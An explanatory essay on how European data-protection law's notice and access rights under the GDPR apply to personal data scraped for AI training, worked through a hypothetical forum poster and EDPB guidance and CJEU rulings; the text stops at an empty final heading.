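# European data-protection law's right to know as a model for AI training-data transparency

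## The right to know in European data-protection law

European data-protection law gives people a right to know what organisations do with information about them. This right is now based mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation that holds data on a person must inform that person without being asked, answer if the person asks, and keep internal records for regulators to inspect. These rules also apply to a company that copies web pages to train an AI model if the pages contain information about identifiable people, although the GDPR was adopted six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and never mentions AI training.

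The right is older than the GDPR. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, traces the present system to the Data Protection Directive of 1995 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The directive required member states to guarantee people access to the data that organisations held on them, along with any available information about its source. Because a directive sets a result and leaves the wording to national law, the right varied from country to country. The GDPR, by contrast, applies directly. Article 8 of the Charter, binding since 2009, makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, separate from the right to privacy in Article 7, and includes a person's right of access to data collected about them. Access to one's own data therefore has constitutional rank in the EU, while ordinary legislation sets the details, such as what a notice contains, how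 long a company has to reply and who must keep a register.

Legislators are now rewriting some of that detail. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their common position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and streamline AI training, and that they will negotiate with the European Parliament next. The provisions below are the law until those negotiations finish.

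### The basic terms, and a forum post from 2012

Suppose that in 2012 a woman in Lyon named Odile wrote on a public forum about a quarrel with her landlord and signed her full name. The page is still online. Years later, a company building a language model, a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it, uses a program to copy the page into its training set, the data the model learns from. As is common in such cases, Odile has never dealt with the company and does not know its name, and the company has no address for her.

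Her post is personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person can be identified indirectly, such as through a location or an online identifier, so the post would probably still qualify if she had signed with a nickname that others could trace to her. Odile is the data subject, the person the data is about. If she named her landlord, he is a data subject too. Her post is still personal data even though anyone can read it. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter from a training course on AI and data protection, warns developers that their obligations still apply when data is public. It adds that a false statement by a model about a real person can also be personal data.

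The legal duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. When the data comes from scraping, the automated copying of web pages, the controller can be hard to identify. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) addresses this problem. It is a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit, opened to public consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, a developer that hires a scraping firm and gives it documented instructions is generally the controller, and the firm may be only a processor, acting on the developer's behalf. If the developer instead takes over a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each is in principle a controller for its own part, and the scraper is not responsible for what the developer does later. If the two plan the scraping and the model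 together, they are joint controllers, and Odile can turn to either. She cannot tell from outside which arrangement applies to her.

A controller also needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) for its processing to be lawful. The EDPB considers consent, the best known of these, most probably unavailable for scraping because the developer cannot reach the people concerned. It adds that publishing something on an open page does not amount to consent to scraping. The absence of a robots.txt file, which a website can use to ask automated programs to stay away, does not amount to consent either. That mostly leaves legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f). A developer relying on it must pursue a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Ruschemeier agrees that no other basis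 is plausible for scraping, but doubts that the last of these tests works, because mass collection makes it almost impossible to identify the individual interests the developer must weigh.

The choice of legal basis is relevant to the right to know. People can object to processing that rests on legitimate interest, and in some circumstances can have their data erased, but only if they know about the processing. Much of the case for informing Odile is that she cannot use her other rights otherwise.

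Each member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent regulator that enforces the GDPR and handles complaints. Odile's is the CNIL, the French authority. A developer based outside Europe can still fall under these regulators, because Article 3 extends the GDPR to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. Ruschemeier concludes that the GDPR covers every generative model in use in the Union.

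### How a developer builds a training set

The EDPB divides scraping into four steps. In the first, the developer decides what to collect. It can set narrow criteria, such as pages in one language or on one topic, or it can let a crawler (a program that follows links from page to page) add every address it finds to its list. A crawler can expand a short list to cover a large part of the web, which raises the risk that the developer will know little about whose data it holds. At this stage the developer can also exclude sites that use robots.txt or a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out) to oppose scraping.

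During extraction, the next step, the scraper transfers the selected data to the developer's storage. Odile's post is technically easy to copy because its text is in the page's code. On sites that load more content as the reader scrolls, the scraper has to imitate a human visitor. During cleaning, the developer removes duplicates and leftover page code, puts dates and numbers into one format and deletes what it does not need. It may or may not delete names at this stage. In the last step, structuring and storing, it filters out low-quality text and puts the rest into a usable format. Odile's post is now one of a great many texts, and its web address and date may be lost unless someone took care to keep them.

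The developer then trains the model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. The trained model contains no file with Odile's name on it, but it may still contain her words. Ruschemeier recounts that researchers have extracted personal information from language models, and that they found this memorisation most often when the training set held several copies of the same text, and more of it in larger models. She treats storing a model as processing under the GDPR unless the developer has anonymised the data in it. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* is more cautious and calls the legal significance of memorisation an open question.

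Collection continues after the model goes on sale. According to the same chapter, many providers retain data from the use of their models to improve performance or diagnose faults. If Odile asks a chatbot for advice about her landlord, the company may hold data about her from both the forum and the conversation, and it must give her somewhat different information about each.

Data lineage is the record of where data came from, who passed it on, how it was changed and which models were trained on it. The GDPR does not use the word "lineage", but several of its provisions depend on someone having kept such a record. Retention is how long an organisation keeps data, together with the rules that limit this. Under Article 5(1)(e), a controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, though it may keep data longer for archiving in the public interest,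 research and statistics. The GDPR does not set a number of years.

### Notices, answers and records

A controller's duty to inform people without being asked depends on where it got their data. Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a controller that collects data directly from a person must give notice at the time, so the chatbot company has to inform Odile when she types. Article 14 covers data from any other source, which includes the forum post. Both notices must identify the controller and state why it wants the data, its legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will keep the data. An Article 14 notice must also describe the categories of data and disclose their source. The controller must send it within a reasonable period and at most one month after obtaining the data, or sooner if it contacts the person or passes the data on before then. For a scraped page, the month starts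 when the page is copied, so the notice can be due well before the model exists. Article 14(5)(b) excuses individual notice where it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and developers that scrape the web have an obvious interest in that exception.

A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose has to inform people before it starts. If the forum's operator had collected posts to run a discussion site and then decided to train a model on them, it would have to give its members a new notice, and unlike the scraper, it might still have their e-mail addresses.

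Under Article 15, the right of access, Odile can ask any organisation whether it is processing data about her. If it is, she is entitled to a copy of the data and to specific information about its use. The courts have had to settle exactly what that information includes. She needs no form, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The Right of Access* confirms that a request may be written or spoken. However, she must know which organisation to ask, and a person whom nobody has notified may not know.

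Internal records reach the public only through the regulators. Article 5(2) requires the controller to comply with the GDPR's basic principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does, a requirement known as accountability. Under Article 30, the controller must also keep a register of its processing activities and show it to the supervisory authority on request. Odile has no right to see the register. The authority can also audit the company, enter its premises and obtain access to all the personal data it needs for its work.

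The provisions line up as follows against the questions that a person in Odile's position might ask.

| Question | Notice given unasked | Answer on request | Article 30 register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you use my data? | The notice itself, under Article 13 or 14 | Article 15(1): yes or no; Article 15(3): a copy | No entry for individuals |
| Where did you get it? | Article 14(2)(f): the source, and whether it was public | Article 15(1)(g): any available information | No entry |
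| Who else has it? | Articles 13(1)(e) and 14(1)(e): recipients or categories of recipient | Article 15(1)(c): recipients or categories of recipient | Article 30(1)(d): categories of recipient |
| How long will you keep it? | Articles 13(2)(a) and 14(2)(a): the period, or the criteria for setting it | Article 15(1)(d): the period where possible, otherwise the criteria | Article 30(1)(f): time limits for erasure, where possible |
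| What is it for? | Articles 13(1)(c) and 14(1)(c): purposes and legal basis | Article 15(1)(a): purposes | Article 30(1)(b): purposes |

The row on sources shows the least coverage. A controller answering a request has to disclose only the source information it has available, and the register has no entry for sources. No provision expressly covers which models the company trained on the data, which matters a good deal in AI. A developer could describe its purpose as training language models without naming any of them.

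Small organisations may not have to keep the register. The present exemption covers those with fewer than 250 employees, but not if their processing is more than occasional, which it surely is at a company whose business is training models. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to widen the exemption. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that the change would free firms with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping a full register, except for high-risk processing. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) adds that the package, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus, still needs formal adoption by the Council. Many AI developers have fewer than 1,000 employees. I expect most of those that scrape the web would still have to keep a full register, because the EDPB regards large-scale scraping as a significant risk to people's rights, but this is not settled.

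### Deadlines, complaints and fines

An organisation must respond to a request within one month of receiving it. It can take two further months if the complexity and number of requests make this necessary, but it must tell the person about the delay, and the reasons for it, within the first month. If it refuses a request, it must also tell the person within one month, explain why, and say that they can complain or go to court. The first copy of the data is normally free.

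If the answer is late or evasive, Odile can complain to a supervisory authority, in particular where she lives, works or believes the infringement took place. The authority that receives her complaint may not be the one that runs the case. She can also sue the company and claim compensation for damage.

When a company processes data across borders, the lead authority is the supervisory authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, normally its central administration in the Union. If the developer runs its European business from Dublin, Odile can still complain to the CNIL, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the investigation and drafts the decision. The other authorities concerned then have four weeks to object, and if the lead authority rejects a reasoned objection, the EDPB settles the dispute.

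Under Article 83 of the GDPR, the maximum fine depends on the provision breached. For breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, including notice and access, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For a missing or defective register, it is half that, €10 million or 2%. In both cases the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €400 million for ignoring requests and up to €200 million for a bad register. Authorities must weigh factors such as intent, the number of people affected and the company's cooperation when setting a fine. They can also order a company to answer a request, erase data or stop the processing.

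## Telling people that their data has been collected for training

Under Article 12 of the GDPR, the notice that a controller must give people without being asked has to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to "provide" the information in it. In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the EDPB, interpreted this to mean that the controller must take active steps, such as sending people the notice or a link to it. Posting it on a website for people to find on their own is normally not enough. But for a developer that scrapes the web, a page on its own website is often the only notice it can easily give.

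### Which notice, and what goes in it

A company can fall under both Article 13 and Article 14 for the same text. Suppose the operator of the forum where Odile complained about her landlord decides to train a model on its members' posts. The operator owes Odile a notice under Article 13 because it collected her post directly from her. It got the landlord's data from Odile, so any notice to him falls under Article 14. A company that scraped the forum would owe both of them a notice under Article 14.

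The two notices overlap heavily, as the full list of contents shows.

| The controller must state | Data collected from the person | Data obtained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Its identity and contact details | Article 13(1)(a) | Article 14(1)(a) |
| How to reach its data protection officer, if it has one | Article 13(1)(b) | Article 14(1)(b) |
| Its purposes and legal basis | Article 13(1)(c) | Article 14(1)(c) |
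| The legitimate interest it pursues, if it relies on one | Article 13(1)(d) | Article 14(2)(b) |
| The categories of data | Not required | Article 14(1)(d) |
| The recipients, or categories of recipient | Article 13(1)(e) | Article 14(1)(e) |
| Any transfer outside the EU, and the safeguards for it | Article 13(1)(f) | Article 14(1)(f) |
| How long it will keep the data, or how it will decide | Article 13(2)(a) | Article 14(2)(a) |
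| The person's rights, including access, erasure and objection | Article 13(2)(b) | Article 14(2)(c) |
| The right to withdraw consent, if it relies on consent | Article 13(2)(c) | Article 14(2)(d) |
| The right to complain to a supervisory authority | Article 13(2)(d) | Article 14(2)(e) |
| Whether the person has to supply the data, and what happens if not | Article 13(2)(e) | Not required |
| The source of the data, and whether it was public | Not required | Article 14(2)(f) |
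| Any fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the logic behind them | Article 13(2)(f) | Article 14(2)(g) |

Developers may find the entry on legitimate interest hard to write, because a company training a general-purpose model often does not know what people will use it for. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB recommends that such a company describe its objective in developing the model, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific. Under Article 21(4), a controller relying on legitimate interest must also explicitly draw people's attention to their right to object, no later than its first communication with them. It must present this right separately from other information, so a sentence deep in a privacy policy would not be enough.

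The articles differ most in their exceptions. Article 13's only exception is that the controller need not tell people what they already know, though the Digital Omnibus proposal would widen it. Article 14 has the same exception and three more, for cases where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, where EU or national law expressly provides for the controller to obtain or disclose the data, and where a duty of professional secrecy requires the data to stay confidential.

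As a result, a forum operator that wants to train on its ten million members' posts cannot cite expense as a reason not to tell them, but a scraper that copied the same posts might be able to. The difference makes some sense, since the operator can usually contact its members, but it gives a company with no relationship to the people concerned an easier legal route to not telling them.

### When notice would take disproportionate effort

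Article 14(5)(b) lists archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as the typical situations for the effort exception. The words "in particular" before that list allow for other purposes. The EDPB accepts this, but warns controllers with other purposes not to rely on the exception routinely. That warning would seem to cover a company building a commercial chatbot, though the company might argue that it is doing research, since recital 159 of the GDPR counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. Either way, the warning is hard to apply to scraping, because a developer that crawls a large part of the web will need the exception every time.

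The developer then has to show that notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Impossibility is a question of fact, such as whether the developer can identify and contact the people. To judge whether the effort is disproportionate, the developer weighs it against the effect on people of not being informed. The effort is fairly easy to estimate in postage and staff time, but the effect is harder. The EDPB does not list the relevant effects at this point in the draft, but its discussion of legitimate interest includes several. For instance, a model may reproduce what it has memorised or help someone identify a person who wrote anonymously. People who fear this may censor themselves.

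The weighing covers the dataset as a whole, not each item in it, and the EDPB names three factors, which it takes from recital 62:

- the number of people concerned;
- the age of the data;
- the safeguards that the controller has adopted.

Informing a larger number of people takes more effort. The age of the data presumably affects both the effort of informing people and the effect of not informing them, since old contact details are often useless and old posts may matter less to the people who wrote them, though a post about an illness or a conviction can do harm for decades. Safeguards reduce the effect of leaving people uninformed.

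Weighing the dataset as a whole makes the test practicable, but it means that a few thousand people whose posts reveal something painful get no separate consideration if the rest of the crawl is trivial. The draft also leaves open what counts as one dataset. A developer that collects only a small forum may have to write to its members, while one that collects the same forum in a web-wide crawl might be excused because of the effort of notifying everyone in the dataset. I doubt that the EDPB intends this, and the final text could fix it with a sentence.

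Article 11 also limits what a developer must do to find people. If the developer's purpose does not require it to identify anyone, it need not collect or keep extra information just to comply with the GDPR. The EDPB encourages developers to strip names and other identifiers from training data, but a developer that does so loses its means of notifying the people concerned. Those people are usually better off overall, though the story told in a post can still identify its writer after the name and e-mail address have been removed.

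Even when a developer passes the test, Article 14(5)(b) requires it to make the information public. The EDPB suggests using a privacy policy or a specific notice on the developer's website. The public information must include everything that an individual notice would, including the sources of the data as precisely as possible, and explain how people can use their rights. Regulators do check whether developers provide such information. In 2023, for example, Italy's Garante objected that OpenAI had informed neither ChatGPT's users nor the people in its training data. Depending on the circumstances, the developer may also need to take other steps, such as publishing its data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people), collecting less data, storing it for a shorter time or replacing names with codes.

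All of this could change. The EDPB closed its consultation on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November its consultation page still had only the July version. Courts would be free to reject even a final version, because it would be guidance.

### Four groups of people

Regulators have applied the notice duty to groups of very different sizes, and the results do not simply follow the number of people.

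The smallest group had applied to the Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science for a grant supplement, which is for students whose permanent disability severely limits the paid work they can do. According to *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI* (Rijo, 2026), the agency wanted to train a system on about 3,000 past applications to check whether new ones came with enough documentation. In 2024, the average wait for a decision was about six months, and information was missing in 64% of the cases handled that year, according to the explanatory notes to the ministry's later bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af SU-loven* (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, 2025). But the files contained names, identity numbers, income details and information about the applicants' health and private lives.

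The agency asked Denmark's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, for its view. Rijo reports that Datatilsynet found, in an opinion of 12 June 2024, that the agency could build the system under existing law but had to contact each applicant directly, by post or digital mail, because a notice on its website was not enough. Datatilsynet described the applicants as "a vulnerable target group".

The files contained both kinds of data. Applicants had sent in much of it themselves, and reusing that for training falls under Article 13(3), the rule on new purposes, which has no exception for disproportionate effort. The agency can also ask hospitals and specialists for medical information, as Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet explains, and that part would fall under Article 14. Even there, the agency would have had a poor case for the exception, because it had contact details for 3,000 people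 and some of the most sensitive information a public body can hold about them.

The agency also planned to keep training the system on future applications. Informing those applicants costs much less, because the notice can go on the application form. An organisation has to pay for letters mainly when it decides to train on data it collected years ago for another reason.

Datatilsynet had also said that the agency would need a clearer legal basis before it used the system on new applications, and the Danish parliament provided one in June 2025. The resulting order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om Uddannelses- og Forskningsstyrelsens anvendelse af kunstig intelligens*, lets the agency use AI on applicants' data when its casework requires it. The agency must still inform people, because the notes to the bill list Articles 13 and 14 among the rules in force and allow any such system only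 if it complies with the GDPR.

In a hypothetical example from the EDPB, a developer wants to fine-tune a language model, that is, train an existing model further for a narrower use. It collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people who share a specialist jargon. The data includes their full names, e-mail addresses and participant numbers. The EDPB concludes that writing to them would not be disproportionate, because the data is recent and the developer has the means to contact them, so it must inform all 5,000 individually. This is an easy case, because sending 5,000 e-mails costs very little.

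Poland's Bisnode case concerned far more people. Bisnode, which sold information about businesses, had copied data from public registers on more than six million people, most of whom were running or had once run a business in their own name. It e-mailed the roughly 90,000 for whom it had an e-mail address and put a notice on its website for everyone else. The company estimated that registered letters to the rest would cost more than 33 million złoty (about €8 million), or somewhat over €1 a person. In March 2019 the Polish data-protection authority fined it about 943,000 złoty, then roughly €220,000, and ordered it to inform the others, even though the data came from public registers. The authority pointed out that the GDPR does not require registered post and that the company had postal addresses.

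Bisnode went to court, and in December 2019 the administrative court in Warsaw upheld the order for people who were still in business or had only suspended their business. The court set aside the part of the order covering people who had given up their businesses, whose details were more likely to be out of date. It also set aside the fine, so the authority had to recalculate it. The judgment fits the EDPB's second factor, the age of the data, although the case did not involve AI and came years before the draft guidelines.

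In the EDPB's other example, a developer collects a very large amount of material, going back 20 years, from social media pages and discussion forums. The material may concern thousands or millions of people. The EDPB finds that notifying each of them would be disproportionate, given the size of the dataset, the age of the posts and the lack of any link between the developer and the people concerned, so the developer publishes the required information on its website instead.

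This example is narrow because the collected data contains no direct identifiers and the developer also excludes pages on which people are directly identifiable. A company that scrapes the same forums and keeps the names is in a different position. The EDPB gives no example of such a company, although it is an obvious case to worry about.

Whether the organisation could reach the people best explains the four results. The Danish agency and the imagined fine-tuner had contact details and had to use them. Bisnode had postal addresses too, but the court upheld the order only for people who had not given up their businesses, whose addresses were more likely to be current. The developer with the 20-year-old posts had no contact details. The EDPB does not list contact details among its three factors, but its reasoning in both examples relies on them. For a developer, having contact details probably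 matters more than the exact size of the dataset.

### What Odile and her landlord would receive

Odile's post falls between the EDPB's two examples. She signed it with her full name, as the members of the closed group did, but it dates from 2012 and the developer has no address for her.

If the developer copied the safeguards in the example of the 20-year-old posts, it would drop her page because she is directly identifiable on it, and the question of telling her would hardly arise. If the developer kept the page with her name, it would have a weaker claim to the exception, because it would have left out a safeguard that the EDPB took into account. It would still have a fair argument, because to write to her it would have to find out which of several women with her name in Lyon wrote the post and where she lives now, and so collect more data about her than it already has. A regulator would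 probably accept a public notice for a large crawl, though the draft does not settle the point.

So Odile would most likely receive nothing. The information would be on the website of a company whose name she does not know. Her landlord would be worse off in one respect, because someone else posted about him on the forum and he may not know that the page exists.

If the forum operator trains the model itself, however, it has to tell Odile first. If the operator instead sells the posts to a developer along with the members' e-mail addresses, the developer is in much the same position as Bisnode and should expect to have to write to her. If the operator leaves the addresses out, the developer can again argue that it cannot reach her.

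### Is a public notice enough?

Critics of the exception can point out that it undermines the rest of the law, since Odile cannot object to a use of her post that she has never heard of. The EDPB observes that scraping often happens without people's knowledge. It adds that personal data cannot easily be deleted from a model after training, so it matters how soon people find out. If Odile reads the notice a year later, she may still get her post removed from the stored training set, but possibly not from the model.

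The Bisnode case provides some evidence that people use their rights when they know about them. Of the roughly 90,000 people the company e-mailed, more than 12,000, or about 13%, objected to its use of their data. At the same rate, nearly 800,000 of the remaining six million or so would have objected. The comparison with AI training is loose, because people may object more readily to a firm that sells their business details than to one that uses an old post as one text among billions. Still, the figure is evidence against the assumption that people stay silent because they do not mind.

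The exception also gives developers an incentive to collect data indiscriminately. A developer that carefully selects a few forums may end up with a group it can identify and must notify, while one that takes everything it can find has a better claim to the exception, although it affects more people. Other parts of the GDPR discourage this. The EDPB expects developers to define precise collection criteria and avoid gathering unnecessary data, and an indiscriminate crawl is harder to justify as a legitimate interest. Those rules may well prevent the worst abuse of the exception, but they do not require developers to notify anyone.

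The case for public notice is mostly practical. To notify everyone in a web crawl individually, a developer would have to identify millions of writers and find their current addresses. The resulting directory would intrude on their privacy more than most training sets do, and every other developer that scraped the same pages would have to build one too. A writer might then get dozens of nearly identical letters and stop reading them. A public notice at least lets journalists, researchers and regulators check what the developer has disclosed.

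The EDPB also describes measures that go beyond a page on the company's website. A developer can publicise its data collection widely, for example through online articles, and publish an updated list of the websites it scrapes. Before collection begins, it can also open an opt-out list on which people enter the details that identify them on particular sites. If Odile heard about such a list in time, she could keep her post out of the training set.

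These measures are voluntary, but the developer has a reason to adopt them, because added safeguards can make its processing lawful when the balance of interests would otherwise go against it. The EDPB says that measures the law already requires do not count for this purpose. On that reasoning, a developer should get no credit for the website notice it had to publish anyway, and would have to offer something more. The draft is not quite consistent on this point, since a privacy policy that names the data sources counts in the developer's favour in its example of an acceptable project.

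I find the practical argument against writing to everyone convincing, but it does not show that a page on the developer's website is the best alternative. Many people in a training set wrote on platforms that still have their e-mail addresses. A developer could ask those platforms to pass on a notice, without learning anyone's address. The EDPB does not propose this. It does consider the case where a platform tells its users that others may scrape their content, but it treats this as a reason the users should have expected the scraping, which helps the developer more than the users.

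Passing notices through platforms would have limits too. Some forums have closed, many old addresses no longer work, and a platform may have little reason to help a company that copied its pages. The notices also wouldn't reach the landlord, whose address the forum never had.

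## What a person can obtain by asking

Even if Odile never receives a notice, she can send a request under Article 15 of the GDPR to any developer she suspects of having copied her forum post, without explaining why she wants to know. The developer cannot refuse on the ground that the search would take disproportionate effort, though it might use that ground to avoid sending a notice. In its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), the EDPB finds no general limit on the effort a controller must make to answer an access request, although a controller may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

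### The three parts of an answer

The controller starts with confirmation, a plain yes or no. If it holds nothing on the person, it says so and the answer ends there. If it does hold something, it must give access to the data itself, normally as a copy. A description such as "forum posts from 2012" is not enough. The controller must also supply the details listed in Article 15(1)(a) to (h):

- (a) why it processes the data;
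- (b) the categories of data;
- (c) the recipients, or categories of recipient;
- (d) how long it will store the data, or how it will decide;
- (e) the person's rights to correction, erasure, restriction and objection;
- (f) the right to complain to a supervisory authority;
- (g) any available information on the source, if the data came from elsewhere;
- (h) any fully automated decisions with serious effects, and the logic behind them.

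Article 15(2) adds the safeguards for any transfer outside the EU.

The list of information a person can request looks much like a privacy notice, but the reply has to be about the person who asked. The EDPB gives the example of a hotel whose privacy notice mentions credit card details. If a guest who paid in cash makes a request, the hotel must leave those details out of its reply. A link to the privacy policy is therefore rarely enough. The list also omits the legal basis, which a notice must include. The EDPB recommends stating it anyway, because some of a person's other rights depend on it.

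The answer should describe the data as it stood when the request arrived, including data that is wrong or that the controller should never have had. If a controller corrected an error before replying, the person could no longer trace where the error came from. A developer that receives Odile's request and realises it should not have scraped the forum would therefore have to show her the post before deleting it, though it cannot produce a post it had deleted before the request arrived.

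Article 15 left several points open, and national courts referred them to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for the courts of all member states. None of the four cases below involved AI training, so the comments about training sets that follow each one are inferences from the court's reasoning.

### Who received the data

In January 2019 an Austrian man, RW, asked the postal company Österreichische Post what data it held on him and who had received it. The company replied that it used data in publishing telephone directories and offered it to trading partners for marketing, and it referred him to a website. After he sued, it added that its customers included mail-order advertisers, IT companies, mailing-list providers, charities and political parties, but it named none of them. Two Austrian courts accepted this answer because Article 15(1)(c) mentions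 "recipients or categories of recipient", which seemed to let the company choose which to disclose.

In *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023), Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether a company may choose to disclose only the categories of recipients of a person's data instead of naming the recipients. The CJEU decided that the choice belongs to the person who asks. It accepted that the GDPR's wording did not settle the question, but reasoned that people cannot ask companies to erase their data if they do not know which companies have it. It also noted that Article 19 already entitles people to learn who the recipients are when a controller passes on a correction or an erasure. The controller must therefore name the actual recipients unless it cannot identify them, for instance because it does not know them yet, or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In those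 cases it may give only the categories.

On this reasoning, a developer that gave another AI company any part of its corpus containing Odile's post would have to name that company to her. It would probably have to name its contractors too. The GDPR defines a recipient as anyone to whom a controller discloses the data, "whether a third party or not", which seems to include a firm hired to label or filter text. A customer that only licenses the finished model is a harder case, because it receives Odile's data only if the model contains it.

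A developer that put its corpus online for anyone to download may not know who took a copy. It could then disclose only the categories of recipients, though the EDPB would still expect it to state their type of activity, sector and location. If it made people register before downloading, it has their names and would have to give them. Not having kept a list would be a poor excuse, since the EDPB considers that controllers need to record the actual recipients to meet their other duties.

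Before the CJEU ruled, CEDPO, a confederation of European data-protection organisations, argued in the consultation on the EDPB's draft that naming every recipient would reveal lists of suppliers and clients that companies protect as trade secrets. The court did not include trade secrets among its exceptions, but it was not asked about them in that case. An AI developer with a confidential data-sharing deal would surely raise the same objection.

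### What counts as a copy

The next case concerned CRIF, which assesses creditworthiness for clients. In December 2018 a man known as F.F. asked it for his data, including copies of e-mails and database extracts that mentioned him. CRIF sent him a summary list. The Austrian data-protection authority rejected his complaint, and the court hearing his challenge asked the CJEU whether a "copy" under Article 15(3) meant a copy of the data or of the documents that contained it.

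Under the CJEU's ruling in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), a person can obtain a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all their personal data. A general description or a list of categories is not enough. There is no separate right to documents, but the controller must provide extracts, or even whole documents, where the person needs them to exercise other rights under the GDPR. The person may need them when the controller has generated the data from other data, or when an empty field conveys something about the person, because the data may make no sense without its context.

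Odile should therefore receive the text of her post from the training set. If the developer has kept both the page it copied and a cleaned version, she should receive both, because the copy she is given must contain all the data undergoing processing. Before training, developers usually convert text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. These numbers would be useless to her, so the developer would have to convert them back into text.

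Some of Odile's data may be in other people's posts. If another member replied, "She still owes him for the carpet," the sentence is about her, but she would need some of the thread to understand it. The developer could send her that part of the thread and would not have to send the rest of the forum or the corpus.

It is harder to say whether a person can obtain the labels that a developer's programs may attach to texts in its corpus, such as quality scores or flags for sensitive subjects. The CJEU also counts information that results from processing a person's data, such as a credit assessment, as personal data. A flag marking Odile's post as an account of a legal dispute is arguably information about her, while a score for the post's formatting is arguably information only about the text. No court has decided which labels on training data are personal data, and many developers would probably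 not think to look for labels when answering a request.

### When and why someone used it

J.M. was an employee and a customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that other staff had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply and after the bank had dismissed him, he asked who had looked at the data, when and why. The bank said that a customer J.M. advised was a creditor of someone who shared J.M.'s surname, and that its internal auditors had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest. The bank refused to identify the employees, and the Finnish regulator agreed with the bank.

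In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish court asked the CJEU whether Article 15 of the GDPR entitled J.M. to information from a bank's access logs about who had consulted his data, when and why. The CJEU held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He was entitled to the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the bank would have to take the employees' own rights into account. Employees who follow their employer's instructions are not "recipients", so the rule from the Austrian Post case did not entitle him to their names. Article 15 covered his request even though the bank had consulted his data years before the GDPR applied, because he made the request afterwards.

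A developer that scraped the forum in 2016 cannot refuse Odile's request on the ground that the GDPR did not yet apply when it collected the data.

The rest of the ruling may help Odile find out which models the company trained on her post, which no item in Article 15(1) expressly covers. If a bank must disclose when and why it looked up a customer's record, a developer must surely disclose when and why it used Odile's post in a training run. She could also ask when the developer copied the page. The EDPB says that the stated purposes must be precise and fit the individual case, so "training language models" might be too vague if the company used her post for only one model.

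The developer can reasonably reply that the bank already had logs showing each consultation of J.M.'s data, whereas a training run processes an enormous corpus automatically and is unlikely to leave a log entry for Odile. The CJEU decided what J.M. could get from existing logs and did not order controllers to create new ones. Odile's argument looks strongest if the developer knows that her post was in a particular dataset and which models it trained on that dataset, because it can then work out the answer without a log of individual posts.

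### Explaining an automated decision

In the fourth case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act.

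CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert recommended that she receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated under the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check the result. The court asked the CJEU how much of this information she was entitled to under Article 15(1)(h).

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every computational step meets this requirement, because most people could not follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. It also said that a system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining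 it.

This part of the judgment would be of little use to Odile against a company that only trains a model. Copying her post into a corpus is not an automated decision about her, so the company's answer under item (h) would usually be "none". If a landlord's agency later used the model to reject her application for a flat without human involvement, she could ask the agency how it had reached that decision. The explanation would concern her application, but it would not have to trace the model's behaviour back to its training data.

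The agency had also argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. An Austrian provision supported this argument by generally excluding access where an answer would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU found that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. If a controller believes that the required information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the competent supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person receives. The CJEU did not specify whether the controller must do this as soon as it withholds something or only after a complaint. In practice, Odile would probably have to complain first.

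### Other people's rights

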